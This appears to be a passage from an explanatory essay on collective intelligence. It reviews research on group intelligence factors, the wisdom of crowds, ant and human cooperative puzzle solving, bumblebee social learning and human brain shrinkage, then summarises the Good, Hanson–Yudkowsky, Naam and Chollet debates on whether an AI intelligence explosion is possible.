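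The choice of tasks may explain part of this gap. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, note that Bates and Gupta used tests closely related to individual intelligence, such as filling in missing letters, and that scores on these tests were strongly correlated. Barlow and Dennis gave 86 online groups tasks such as brainstorming about tourism and choosing between college applicants, and only half of the correlations between these tasks were positive. Groups may therefore have a general ability to solve problems with clear right answers, but not one that extends to all the work they do.

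Rowe and colleagues reviewed 14 studies. Every attempt by Woolley's team and its collaborators to find the c factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. On average, c correlated more strongly with performance on a separate task (0.26) than members' average intelligence did (0.06), but all except one of the studies behind the 0.26 came from Woolley and her collaborators. Earlier reviews of work teams and other groups had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' intelligence and group performance. About 80% of the studies were also too small to detect such correlations reliably.

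Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley and Thomas Malone from the 2010 paper, came to a more favourable conclusion in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor, c, that predicted performance on other tasks. How a group worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by its members' skill. Carnegie Mellon University described the group's process as about twice as important as individual skill. Even so, individual skill had a larger role than most accounts of the 2010 paper gave it.

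The social explanation remains uncertain. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between c and turn-taking, social sensitivity or the share of women. The test that uses photographs of eyes may also measure something broader than reading faces. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), Engel, Woolley and colleagues found that the test predicted c equally well in groups that communicated only by text, which they took as evidence of a general skill at understanding other people. Scores may also partly reflect general intelligence, since Bates and Gupta found that the two were related. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) adds that many people score near the maximum, which makes them hard to tell apart.

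Researchers close to the original project have since revised the idea of a single factor. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies with the same number of people and groups as in 2021. They found that three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, described the results well.

### What happens when people see each other's guesses

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of sharing guesses. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in a year. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the average of their group's guesses, some saw every guess, and some saw nothing.

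When students could see what others thought, their guesses became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues worried that someone relying on such a group for advice might mistake its agreement for evidence.

Page's identity explains how opinions can narrow without making the crowd more accurate. Suppose the true value is 100, and Ana, Ben and Carla guess 90, 102 and 120. They see the average, 104, and each move halfway towards it, to 97, 103 and 112. Diversity falls from 152 to 38 and the average squared error from 168 to 54, but the average guess is still 104. If they do the same again, they reach 100.5, 103.5 and 108. The true value is now below all three guesses, so even someone who looks at all of them would probably not suspect that it is 100.

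After sharing guesses, individual members are on average closer to the truth than when they started. The psychologist Simon Farrell made this point about the Zurich students in a reply, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011). So whether sharing is harmful depends on whether the aim is to inform each person or to get a good estimate from the group.

In the example, everyone moved by the same fraction. If more accurate people change their minds less, the average itself can improve. Suppose Ben keeps his guess of 102, while Ana moves a quarter of the way to the average of 104 and Carla moves three quarters. Their guesses are then 93.5, 102 and 108, which average 101.2. The group's error falls from 4 to 1.2, which is less than Ben's error of 2.

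Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found such an effect in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). In their online experiment, 1,360 people made estimates alone and then revised them twice after seeing their contacts' average guess. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because people who had started closer to the truth tended to revise less. When one person was connected to all the others, the group moved towards that person's guess, accurate or not. If Ana and Ben both moved halfway towards Carla's 120, the average of all three would rise from 104 to 112. Krush was similarly central to the World Team, which helped the team for 40 moves and hurt it on move 54.

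In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (2020), Almaatouq and colleagues asked participants to estimate the strength of correlations in scatter plots, and gave some people much clearer plots than others. When participants could see how accurate others had been and change whose guesses they saw, the groups' estimates became more accurate than those of their best member. Feedback about past accuracy let the group give more weight to its better judges without ignoring everyone else. In Becker and colleagues' study, participants could give better judges more weight only through their own confidence, which helps only if confident people tend to be right.

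Discussion can also make a crowd's estimates more accurate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had an audience of 5,180 people answer questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Each group could reason about the question, and because the groups did not hear one another, their errors could still partly cancel out.

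### When a group beats its best member

Whether a group can beat its best member depends largely on how the members' efforts combine. The lecture notes *Task performance* describe the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of tasks. If contributions add up, as when people pull a rope, a group easily beats its strongest member, even if everyone pulls a little less hard than they would alone. Climbers roped together can go only as fast as the slowest, so the group can't beat its best member however well they cooperate. Most intellectual work is less clear-cut than either of these examples.

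For judgments, it helps if members are about equally good and can tell each other how sure they are. Bahrami and colleagues tested this in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010) by asking pairs of people which of two brief displays contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When the partners disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each partner is to contrast, the researchers' model predicts that the pair's sensitivity will be

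(s₁ + s₂)/√2

Two equal partners should be 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. If one is only 30% as sensitive as the other, the pair should reach 1.3/1.41 = 92% of the better partner's sensitivity, so the better partner would do better alone. Working together should help only if the weaker partner is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, as sensitive as the stronger. In the experiments, as predicted, similar partners did better together than the better of the two did alone, and very unequal partners did worse. Pairs who were not allowed to talk gained nothing.

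The model also explains why unequal pairs do worse than their better member. Each partner reports how sure they are, but the weaker one doesn't know that her confidence is less reliable. A pair that knew each partner's past accuracy could discount her opinion by the right amount, much as the groups that saw past scores did in Almaatouq and colleagues' experiment.

On reasoning problems, a group's performance depends partly on whether its members can recognize a right answer or a good idea. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave students a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. The students could propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and learn the answer in letters. Groups of three, four or five clearly passed the best-member test, cracking the code in fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals,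 and groups of five did no better than groups of three. In a group, one person might notice a useful sum and another might deduce something from its result, and everyone could check both.

Groups can also catch mistakes that their members miss. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 experiment in which Marjorie Shaw compared individuals with groups of four on logic puzzles and verbal problems. The groups solved them much more often. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

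Most of the early experiments in that survey compared groups with typical individuals, so they are weaker evidence than Laughlin's. Still, one of them, by Thorndike in 1938, suggests a limit to the advantage of groups. Groups beat individuals at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. People solving a crossword can work on different clues and check each answer against the crossing letters, while people making one have to agree on a single grid, where changing one word may mean changing several others.

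## Insect colonies and human societies compared, 2021 to 2025

Sasaki and Pratt compared how well ant colonies and lone ants choose a nest, and Laughlin compared how well human groups and lone people crack a letter code. These tasks have little in common, so comparing the two species directly requires a problem that one ant, one person or a group of either can attempt. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a survey of research on things that propel themselves, suggests using puzzles that keep the same form at any size. Among its examples is the task facing longhorn crazy ants, which carry small pieces of food alone and large ones in a team, and have to get both through tight passages.

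Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people the same puzzle in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025). The paper appeared online in December 2024, and some news outlets reported that ants had beaten humans.

### The same puzzle at two scales

The task was a version of the piano movers' problem, which involves moving an awkwardly shaped object through a cramped space. The load was a large T, and the arena was a rectangle with three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious move, pushing the T's long end straight into the first slit, doesn't work. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns.

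The researchers built the arena and the T in several sizes with the same proportions. According to Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26. The ants, each about 3 mm long, pulled a T that smelled of food towards their nest beyond the second slit. The people pulled a T on wheels, using handles with meters that recorded each person's force.

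Some human groups could talk freely. In others, the researchers banned speech and gestures and had everyone wear a surgical mask and sunglasses, so people could communicate only by pulling on the load. Ants also communicate through the load they carry. They normally use pheromone too, but it was practically useless in this puzzle.

| Who moved the load | How many solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few |
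| About 7 ants | About half, eventually |
| About 80 ants | All, eventually |
| One person | About 60% in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could not talk | About 17% in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could talk | About 75% in under 13 attempts |

These approximate figures come from Giancotti's *My Notes on*, a commentary that quotes the paper at length. The ants' 100% and the people's 60% are not directly comparable, because only the people's figures have a limit on the number of attempts. Ants did much better in large groups, while people who couldn't talk did much worse in groups than alone. Groups of people who could talk did slightly better than individuals but took considerably longer.

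### How 80 ants remember a direction

An ant that has just grabbed the load pulls it towards the nest. After about ten seconds she stops leading and tends to pull in the direction the load is moving at the point where she holds it. Dreyer and colleagues built these rules into a simulation. The simulated ants had no information about the puzzle's overall shape, but they closely matched the performance of real ones.

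When a small group of ants carries the load, it wanders almost at random and gets stuck in dead ends. In a large group, each ant has little effect, so the load keeps moving in the same direction. When it hits a wall, it slides along it until it reaches an opening. People can get out of many mazes similarly, by keeping one hand on the wall. The ants' load also sometimes drifts off the wall and hits it somewhere else, which stops it from going round in circles.

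A simple example shows why larger groups keep a load moving in one direction for longer. Suppose that at each moment every ant independently pulls the way the load is already moving with probability 0.6 and the opposite way with probability 0.4, and that the load follows the majority. The load then reverses 40% of the time with one ant, 29% with seven and 3% with 81. It therefore keeps its direction for an average of 2.5 moments with one ant, 3.5 with seven and about 30 with 81. The effect is probably stronger in real groups, because followers align more closely with the load when there are more of them.

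Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory that emerges in the group. No ant has to remember where the load was heading, because the direction of the others' pull preserves that information. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but the majority here keeps to the last direction whether or not it was a good one.

Ants carrying a load together must also be able to change direction when some of them have new information. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* describes an experiment in which a robot nudged a load that ants were moving around a fixed hinge. Reversing the load took about as much force as two or three ants can exert. The ants responded most at a particular group size, close to the point where disordered pulling becomes ordered. In smaller groups, disordered pulling probably masks the nudge, and in larger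 ones too many ants are already pulling the other way.

### Why silence made people worse

The meters in the handles showed that silent people coordinated much as ants do. A few people pulled first, and the sum of their pulls set the direction, which amounts to a majority vote. Everyone else quickly joined in. If those first few had each pulled the way they thought best, the group might have benefited from having more people, as a jury does.

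Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people instead pulled the way they expected others to pull. Suppose each of nine people sees that the T won't go straight through the slit but expects the other eight to try it. If they care more about agreeing than about being right, all nine pull straight ahead and make a mistake that none of them would have made alone. Some people also had a poor view of the slits from where they stood, which may have made the obvious move more tempting.

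Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds in discussion before they moved anything, which gave people time to argue for less obvious moves. But Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that these groups performed about as well as their average member and worse than their best one. If each person has a 60% chance of solving the puzzle in under 13 attempts, at least one of six people working separately would succeed 99.6% of the time, whereas the talking groups succeeded about 75% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues concluded that talking did little to help groups identify a competent member and follow that person's lead.

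### Did ants beat humans?

Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) included the line "A group of ants beats a group of humans at problem solving". A video from WHYY, an American public broadcaster, said 80 ants could beat 16 people, though neither of the two human group sizes in the experiment was 16.

On average, people outperformed ants, and one person working alone did better than a large group of ants. Even the silent groups mostly did better than the ants, and the only overlap was that the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. The silence rule also hampered people far more than ants, since people normally coordinate by talking. The rule helped show what happens when both species can communicate only by pushing and pulling, but it makes the experiment a poor test of which species solves problems better in groups.

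The ants gained more from numbers than people did, partly because they had more room to improve: a lone ant almost always failed, while a lone person usually succeeded. It is also hard to tell from success rates alone whether the large ant groups passed the best-member test. If one lone ant in twenty solved the puzzle, 80 ants working separately would include a successful one about 98% of the time. The load's long, steady slides along the walls are better evidence of a real group ability, because lone ants did not produce them.

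The puzzle also left out much of what makes human groups effective. Giancotti points out that the participants had no pen and paper, books about geometric puzzles, training or a day to think.

### Two kinds of society

Ofer Feinerman, whose team ran the experiment, links the result to kinship. He told the Weizmann Institute that a colony is a family of sisters with common interests, and that the findings support the idea of the colony as a superorganism. In longhorn crazy ants, a queen's daughter queens are clones of her and her sons are clones of her mate, so even the workers of related queens are as closely related as sisters. Most ant workers also have little chance to breed, so they do best by helping the colony. By contrast, people cooperate with strangers and compete with relatives, and a person can gain at the group's expense.

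The experiment did not vary kinship, however, and a lack of common interest probably does not explain why the people who did not speak did badly. They had volunteered to solve the puzzle, and the meters showed them pulling together once the load moved. Conflicting interests matter more when someone can benefit by hiding information or letting others do the work.

Insect colonies and human societies both divide labour, but differently. Besides the split between queens and workers, some ant species have workers with different bodies for different jobs, such as the large-headed workers of big-headed ants. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues note in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021) that people can specialize full-time without giving up reproduction. People can also retrain. Neither kind of specialization played much part in the puzzle, where an ant switched from leader to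 follower in about ten seconds.

An ant usually knows much less about the group's task than a person does. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes longhorn crazy ants that remove gravel-sized obstacles before their nestmates arrive with a load. They mostly clear the pieces likely to block the load, and it reaches the nest sooner. An ant starts clearing when she comes across a fresh scent mark from a nestmate and needs no further information to continue, even though the behavior looks like planning. Individual knowledge still matters. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, a group that relied only on its collective motion would get stuck in dead ends, and individual ants free it by using their own sense of direction.

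People saw the puzzle as a whole, so they could rule out hopeless moves in advance. But they formed different plans, which they had to reconcile before acting. The ants had no differences to reconcile because they all followed the same simple rules.

When ants carry a load together, they all feel it move, so adding another ant doesn't give the others more messages to read. Adding a person to a conversation does require more communication, because the newcomer has to hear the others and be heard by them. But a tug conveys little more than a direction, and it can't explain why the obvious route fails, as a sentence can. Ants also leave scent trails, a form of stigmergy, but these too carry far less detail than language.

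Insect colonies and human societies differ most in how long knowledge lasts. The ants lose their memory of a direction when they let go of the load, and scent trails fade. Most of the rules that workers follow come from their genes. Human societies keep know-how after its inventors die, through what Henrich calls the collective brain. Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have worked out alone.

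### Bumblebees and the two-step box

Experiments with bumblebees have weakened that claim. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), a trained bee showed her colony one of two ways to open a box of sugar solution. That method spread, and bees kept preferring it even after they discovered the other. But some bees in colonies without a trained demonstrator also opened the box, so a bee could invent this behavior alone.

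Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) made a harder box for *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to reach the sugar. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony for 24 days. No bee opened a box, though one pushed a blue tab all the way without going on to the red one.

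The demonstrator bees readily learned to push the red tab, but even they would not touch the blue one until the researchers put sugar under it too, then gradually removed this extra reward. Training took about two days, and reluctant bees sometimes needed a few open boxes to keep them interested.

The researchers then paired trained demonstrators with 15 bees that had never seen a puzzle box. After 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes each, five of the 15 could open the box alone, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab. They had spent at most about 13 hours with the boxes, compared with 36 or 72 hours for the colonies without a demonstrator.

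All five bees that learned the task were among the ten whose demonstrators squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned it. Squeezing brings the first step closer to the reward, and an observer that followed close behind would have made much the same movement herself, so she could have learned to connect the first step with the reward without imitating anyone in the usual sense. But with so few bees, all five successes would still have fallen among those ten about 8% of the time if the technique made no difference.

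Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that one bee in a million might solve the puzzle box alone. That would hardly change the comparison, since a third of the observers learned to solve it within hours. Foraging bees in an earlier study worked for about eight days on average and 22 at most, so the longest test gave the colony more time than a typical bee spends foraging.

The bees and van Leeuwen's chimpanzees are good evidence that an animal can learn from others something it is very unlikely to discover itself. This removes one proposed barrier between humans and other species, but it does not show that bumblebees have cumulative culture. The bees did not improve the skill, and researchers taught it to the first bees using a reward that a wild bee would not find. Some bees that learned by watching later became demonstrators, but only after direct training, so the skill did not pass down a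 chain of bees unaided.

Wild bumblebees in temperate regions would have trouble building on such a skill anyway. Their colonies usually last one generation, and the young queens that survive may have little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Bridges and colleagues think honeybees, stingless bees and tropical bumblebees are better places to look for culture, because their colonies can last for years.

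### Did human brains shrink as groups took over thinking?

DeSilva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that human brains had shrunk because people could rely on others for knowledge and decisions. They compiled the brain volumes of 985 skulls of apes, early humans and modern people from the last ten million years, and looked for points where the trend changed. Brain growth accelerated about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago. About 3,000 years ago, brains began to shrink, some 50 times faster than they had grown. At the estimated rate, they would have lost about 11% of their volume by now.

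DeSilva and colleagues argued that other explanations did not fit. People's bodies also became smaller, but an earlier calculation suggested that this accounted for only 22 cubic centimetres (cc) of the reduction, less than a fifth of the total. Some researchers think humans domesticated themselves by removing aggressive individuals, since domestic animals also have smaller brains, but they place that process at least 80,000 years ago. The spread of complex societies seemed to fit a date of 3,000 years ago better, and it could explain smaller brains because people in these societies could share decisions and store information outside their heads.

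The researchers used ants as a model because ants live in societies of many sizes and their brains can be examined, unlike those of extinct humans. A worker with a narrower job may need less brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. But the evidence is mixed. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* notes that in some ants, species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains. DeSilva and colleagues expected social life to increase brain size in some circumstances and reduce it in others, so we can't infer from ants which to expect in humans.

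Selection also works differently in ants and humans. A cleverer ant worker rarely has more offspring of her own, so selection acts on her brain mainly through the colony's success. A cleverer person may still do better than her neighbours, even if they all share a great deal.

In Burgelman, James Traniello, who co-wrote *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size 3,000 Years Ago?*, attributes the decrease to groups being smarter than their smartest member. Most groups that have been measured are not, but the hypothesis requires only the weaker claim that people with smaller brains could manage as well as before because others supplied some of what they needed to know.

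Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the skulls could not support the claim that human brains shrank around 3,000 years ago. Only 23 came from the period in question, between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. More than half of the skulls dated from the last 100 years. When Villmoare and Grabowski limited the data to modern humans and used one average for each century, they found no significant change around 3,000 years ago. They concluded that human brain size had been remarkably stable for 300,000 years.

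In their reply, *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) accepted that their sample had few skulls from the important period, and they added more skulls. They objected to averaging by century, because a century with one unusual skull then counts as much as a century with hundreds. In their revised data, brain volume averaged 1,458 cc in modern humans from before the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago, and 1,304 cc in recent people. They also cited many earlier studies that had found a reduction of 100 to 150 cc, including one based on about 14,000 skulls.

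The reply makes it unlikely that brain size stayed the same, but comparing ice-age skulls with recent ones can't show when or why it changed. Brain size is also a poor guide to how much thinking someone does alone. By the same researchers' conversion, Albert Einstein's brain was about 1,291 cc, slightly below their average for recent people.

A better test would compare regions, because complex societies arose at different times in different places. If they caused the shrinkage, brains should have shrunk first where those societies appeared first. The 2021 analysis could not check this because it pooled skulls from around the world. One study that DeSilva and his co-authors cite in support of a general decline found a reduction of about 10% in a sample from East Asia and Australia, which may count against their explanation. If brains shrank as much among Australian hunter-gatherers as among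 Chinese farmers, the growth of large, complex societies can't be the main cause.

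## The argument that civilization, not a single mind, builds AI, 1965 to 2020

If people have long let others do part of their thinking, a machine that outthinks any one of them may still be less capable than the society that built it. The classic argument for an intelligence explosion leaves this possibility out. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Later writers quote the version in his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

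Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities "of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, so such a machine could build more capable successors. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century.

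Good's definition compares the machine with one man at a time, but his inference requires a machine that can replace a whole team, because nobody designs a modern computer alone. Suppose the next generation of computers takes a thousand engineers five years to design, and a new machine does as much design work as fifty of them. The machine far surpasses every engineer, as the definition requires, but it would need a hundred years to do the job alone, and adding it to the team would increase the team's output by only 5%.

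It also needs each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, compares machine design with chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If a machine improves at a rate that depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, its progress is barely faster than a straight line. For example, a machine might gain one point a year at an intelligence of 10, two at 100 and three at 1,000, so its growth rate would fall from 10% a year to 0.3%. The writer found it very plausible that machine design works like this, though nobody knows. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, similarly argues that later defences of the intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

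### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Their posts appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected fast change. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth, and Yudkowsky describes him as predicting that the next one would let the economy double every month. But Hanson expected this growth to come from many firms and machines improving one another, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI might advance far beyond everyone else.

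Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Tools often help improve one another, but by Hanson's count, no more than three bursts of such improvement in human history had been big enough to change the world's growth rate substantially.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, email, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people used them. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key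 ideas would have helped. In his view, most tools become effective only after thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that nothing in human history had yet improved the thing that does the improving, except in small ways. Cats, for example, did not redesign the natural selection that produced them. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part.

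He compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. A wheelbarrow that starts 10 metres from a wall and moves away at a steady 1 metre per second is 70 metres away after a minute. If its speed is instead always a tenth of its distance from the wall, it starts at the same speed but is about 4 kilometres away after a minute. The comparison assumes that speed grows in proportion to distance. Under the logarithmic rule, the second wheelbarrow would hardly accelerate. Yudkowsky replied to this kind of objection that natural selection had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards humans. That is some evidence, but it is hard to say what counts as a step of equal size. He also allowed that an AI below some threshold of ability would make no progress, like a chimpanzee trying to rewrite its own brain.

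Hanson tested the theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, they should coincide with the largest increases in growth. But farming and industry raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did, and neither changed the brain. Yudkowsky had pointed to writing and science as smaller changes to the improver. Hanson objected that few early farmers could write, and that what they wrote didn't help much with farming. He thought farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place, and industry when the economy was large enough to support networks of specialists. Both explanations resemble Henrich's collective brain.

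Even a real advantage may not stay with one project. Hanson listed conditions that help rivals keep up, such as information leaks, shared standards, and firms' need for one another's products. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all others. Yudkowsky agreed that everything on the list mattered but put most weight on how quickly a competitor can turn its own output into new resources. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

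Hanson has kept his position. In a passage quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, he likens a local explosion to "a super-villain comic book plot" and says that in 60 years of research, the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them fairly specific. If he is right, a project can't get far ahead with one deep insight, because it has to improve thousands of things.

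However, Engelbart's case is weaker evidence than it looks. His tools helped people write and share documents, but people still had to think of the improvements. If a tool could generate improvements too, team size would no longer limit how many small ones could be made.

### Intel as a superintelligence

In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam argued that superhuman intelligences already existed and were improving themselves. He meant groups of people who work together with the help of software and vast stores of online knowledge. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam's main example, the chipmaker Intel. Its engineers design chips on computers. Faster chips allow more detailed simulations and let software do more of the design work, which helps Intel make the next chips even faster.

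By Good's reasoning, this loop might have led to an explosion. Naam pointed out that Intel's percentage growth instead slowed as the company got larger, and that Google's did too, whether measured by revenue, employees or servers. He concluded that positive feedback is powerful, but that negative feedback usually appears as well and slows growth.

A company's growth rate can fall even as it adds more each period. If it grows from 10 units to 20, then 35, then 55, its growth rate drops from 100% to 75% to 57%, while the amount it adds rises from 10 to 15 to 20. Revenue is also a poor measure of how well Intel designs chips, since it depends on demand. In a later debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam himself said that computing power was growing exponentially. The feedback loop in which Intel used computers to design better chips had kept working, even though the company's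 growth had slowed.

He argued there that extra computing power helps little with many problems. Suppose a program has to check every possible selection from a list of items. Each additional item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. But this limit applies only if the program keeps the same method. A machine that can design machines could also look for a better method, which may save more time than a faster chip.

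Intel's engineers also slowed the loop, because they did not get faster as its chips did. Naam's example shows that a superhuman group can improve its own tools without causing an intelligence explosion. This is a good answer to Good's claim that such an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it does not show what would happen if machines replaced the engineers.

Vinding thinks even that would change less than people expect. In a 2016 book, revised in 2024, he argues that new tools have always come from a huge collection of existing tools, and that human ingenuity is only one part of this system. Computers already do calculations for designers that no person could do. If a million times as many agents suddenly began working on software, he argues, they would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. An intelligence explosion would therefore require an explosion of the whole economy.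 He accepts that economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

### Chollet's argument, step by step

The most detailed case that civilization builds AI came from François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. He called his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he helped to found. The argument comes down to five premises:

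1. All intelligence is specialized. It works only on certain problems, and depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing.
2. Most human problem-solving ability is outside the brain, in things such as books, computers, mathematics and science. A better brain would therefore add little by itself.
3. No single person can build an AI more intelligent than a person. Only civilization can, through the work of countless people over a very long time.
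4. What is true of one person will also be true of one AI, so no AI will be able to build a better one alone.
5. Civilization is already improving itself, but bottlenecks keep its progress roughly linear.

If all five are true, AI systems will contribute to civilization's steady progress, and civilization will use them to build better ones, but there will be no intelligence explosion.

### Specialized minds and clever people

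Chollet supported the first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that this average is irrelevant because nearly all possible problems are patternless, unlike the real world.

He illustrated the point with coins. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

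(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 151/227 chance of heads, or about two thirds. A forecaster who always says 73% will do slightly better than the rule on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but much worse on most other coins. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, a person soon notices, while Laplace's rule keeps giving each side about half. None of these methods works on every sequence, but the rule copes with a wider range than the fixed forecast, and a person copes with a wider range than the rule.

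The first premise is therefore true only in a sense that doesn't support Chollet's conclusion. Evolution specialized human brains for life on Earth, yet people have walked on the Moon. Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. But to speed up AI research, an AI would need to be ahead only on the dimensions that the research uses.

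The second premise is better supported. Franklin's crew had capable brains and a large library, but they still died in a region where the Netsilik were able to live. Chollet cited children who grow up without human contact and never acquire language, and people with very high IQs who don't solve correspondingly great problems or gain exceptional power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered the point about IQ with counterexamples: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?"

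Yudkowsky replied that people are too alike for their differences to reveal much. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore tend to be nearly universal. Even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. As for the isolated children, natural selection did not favour brains that could develop without company because children always had it, but that doesn't make such a brain impossible to build.

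These replies show that human limits need not apply to machines, but not that a machine could do without books, tools and other people's knowledge. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person, so they expect machines to overtake people gradually. A machine might pass someone with few tools long before it passed a well-equipped laboratory.

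### From one person to one AI

The third premise is true, since nobody working alone could make even a computer from raw materials. Chollet assumed in the fourth that an AI would be in the same position. This follows only if an AI has the same limits as a person, and two of those limits don't apply to an AI.

Unlike a person, a machine can be copied. The machine in the earlier example did the work of fifty engineers when a thousand were needed. Twenty copies would equal the whole team, and a thousand could finish five years' work in about five weeks if the work divided perfectly. Even if the machine were no better than one engineer, a thousand copies could match the team. In practice, some of the work would have to wait for other work, and the copies would need a great many chips. They would also tend to make the same mistakes, which would matter more if they were voting on an answer, as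 a jury does, than if they were dividing up work.

Copying also avoids most of the time that education takes. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post about the same dispute, notes that training a human expert from scratch takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. Chollet himself thought that the time scientists need for training slows science. As Yudkowsky put it, every new human has to start again because nobody can paste in what the last one knew.

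Chollet could reply that a thousand copies are a society, so a society would still be building AI. Yudkowsky had objected early in his answer that the word "individual" added nothing to Chollet's description of the intelligence explosion. He argued that if a hundred agents pursue goals coherently, the consequences for everyone else are the same as if they were one. This is a good reply as long as the copies act coherently, which copying alone doesn't guarantee. But even if the copies count as a society, Chollet's argument would no longer rule out an explosion, because a society of AIs could cause one.

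The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that the people who change history seldom do so by intelligence alone, but he thought that simulating a larger, faster population of average humans would accelerate scientific discovery. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if human ability is largely collective, provided the collective can run on computers.

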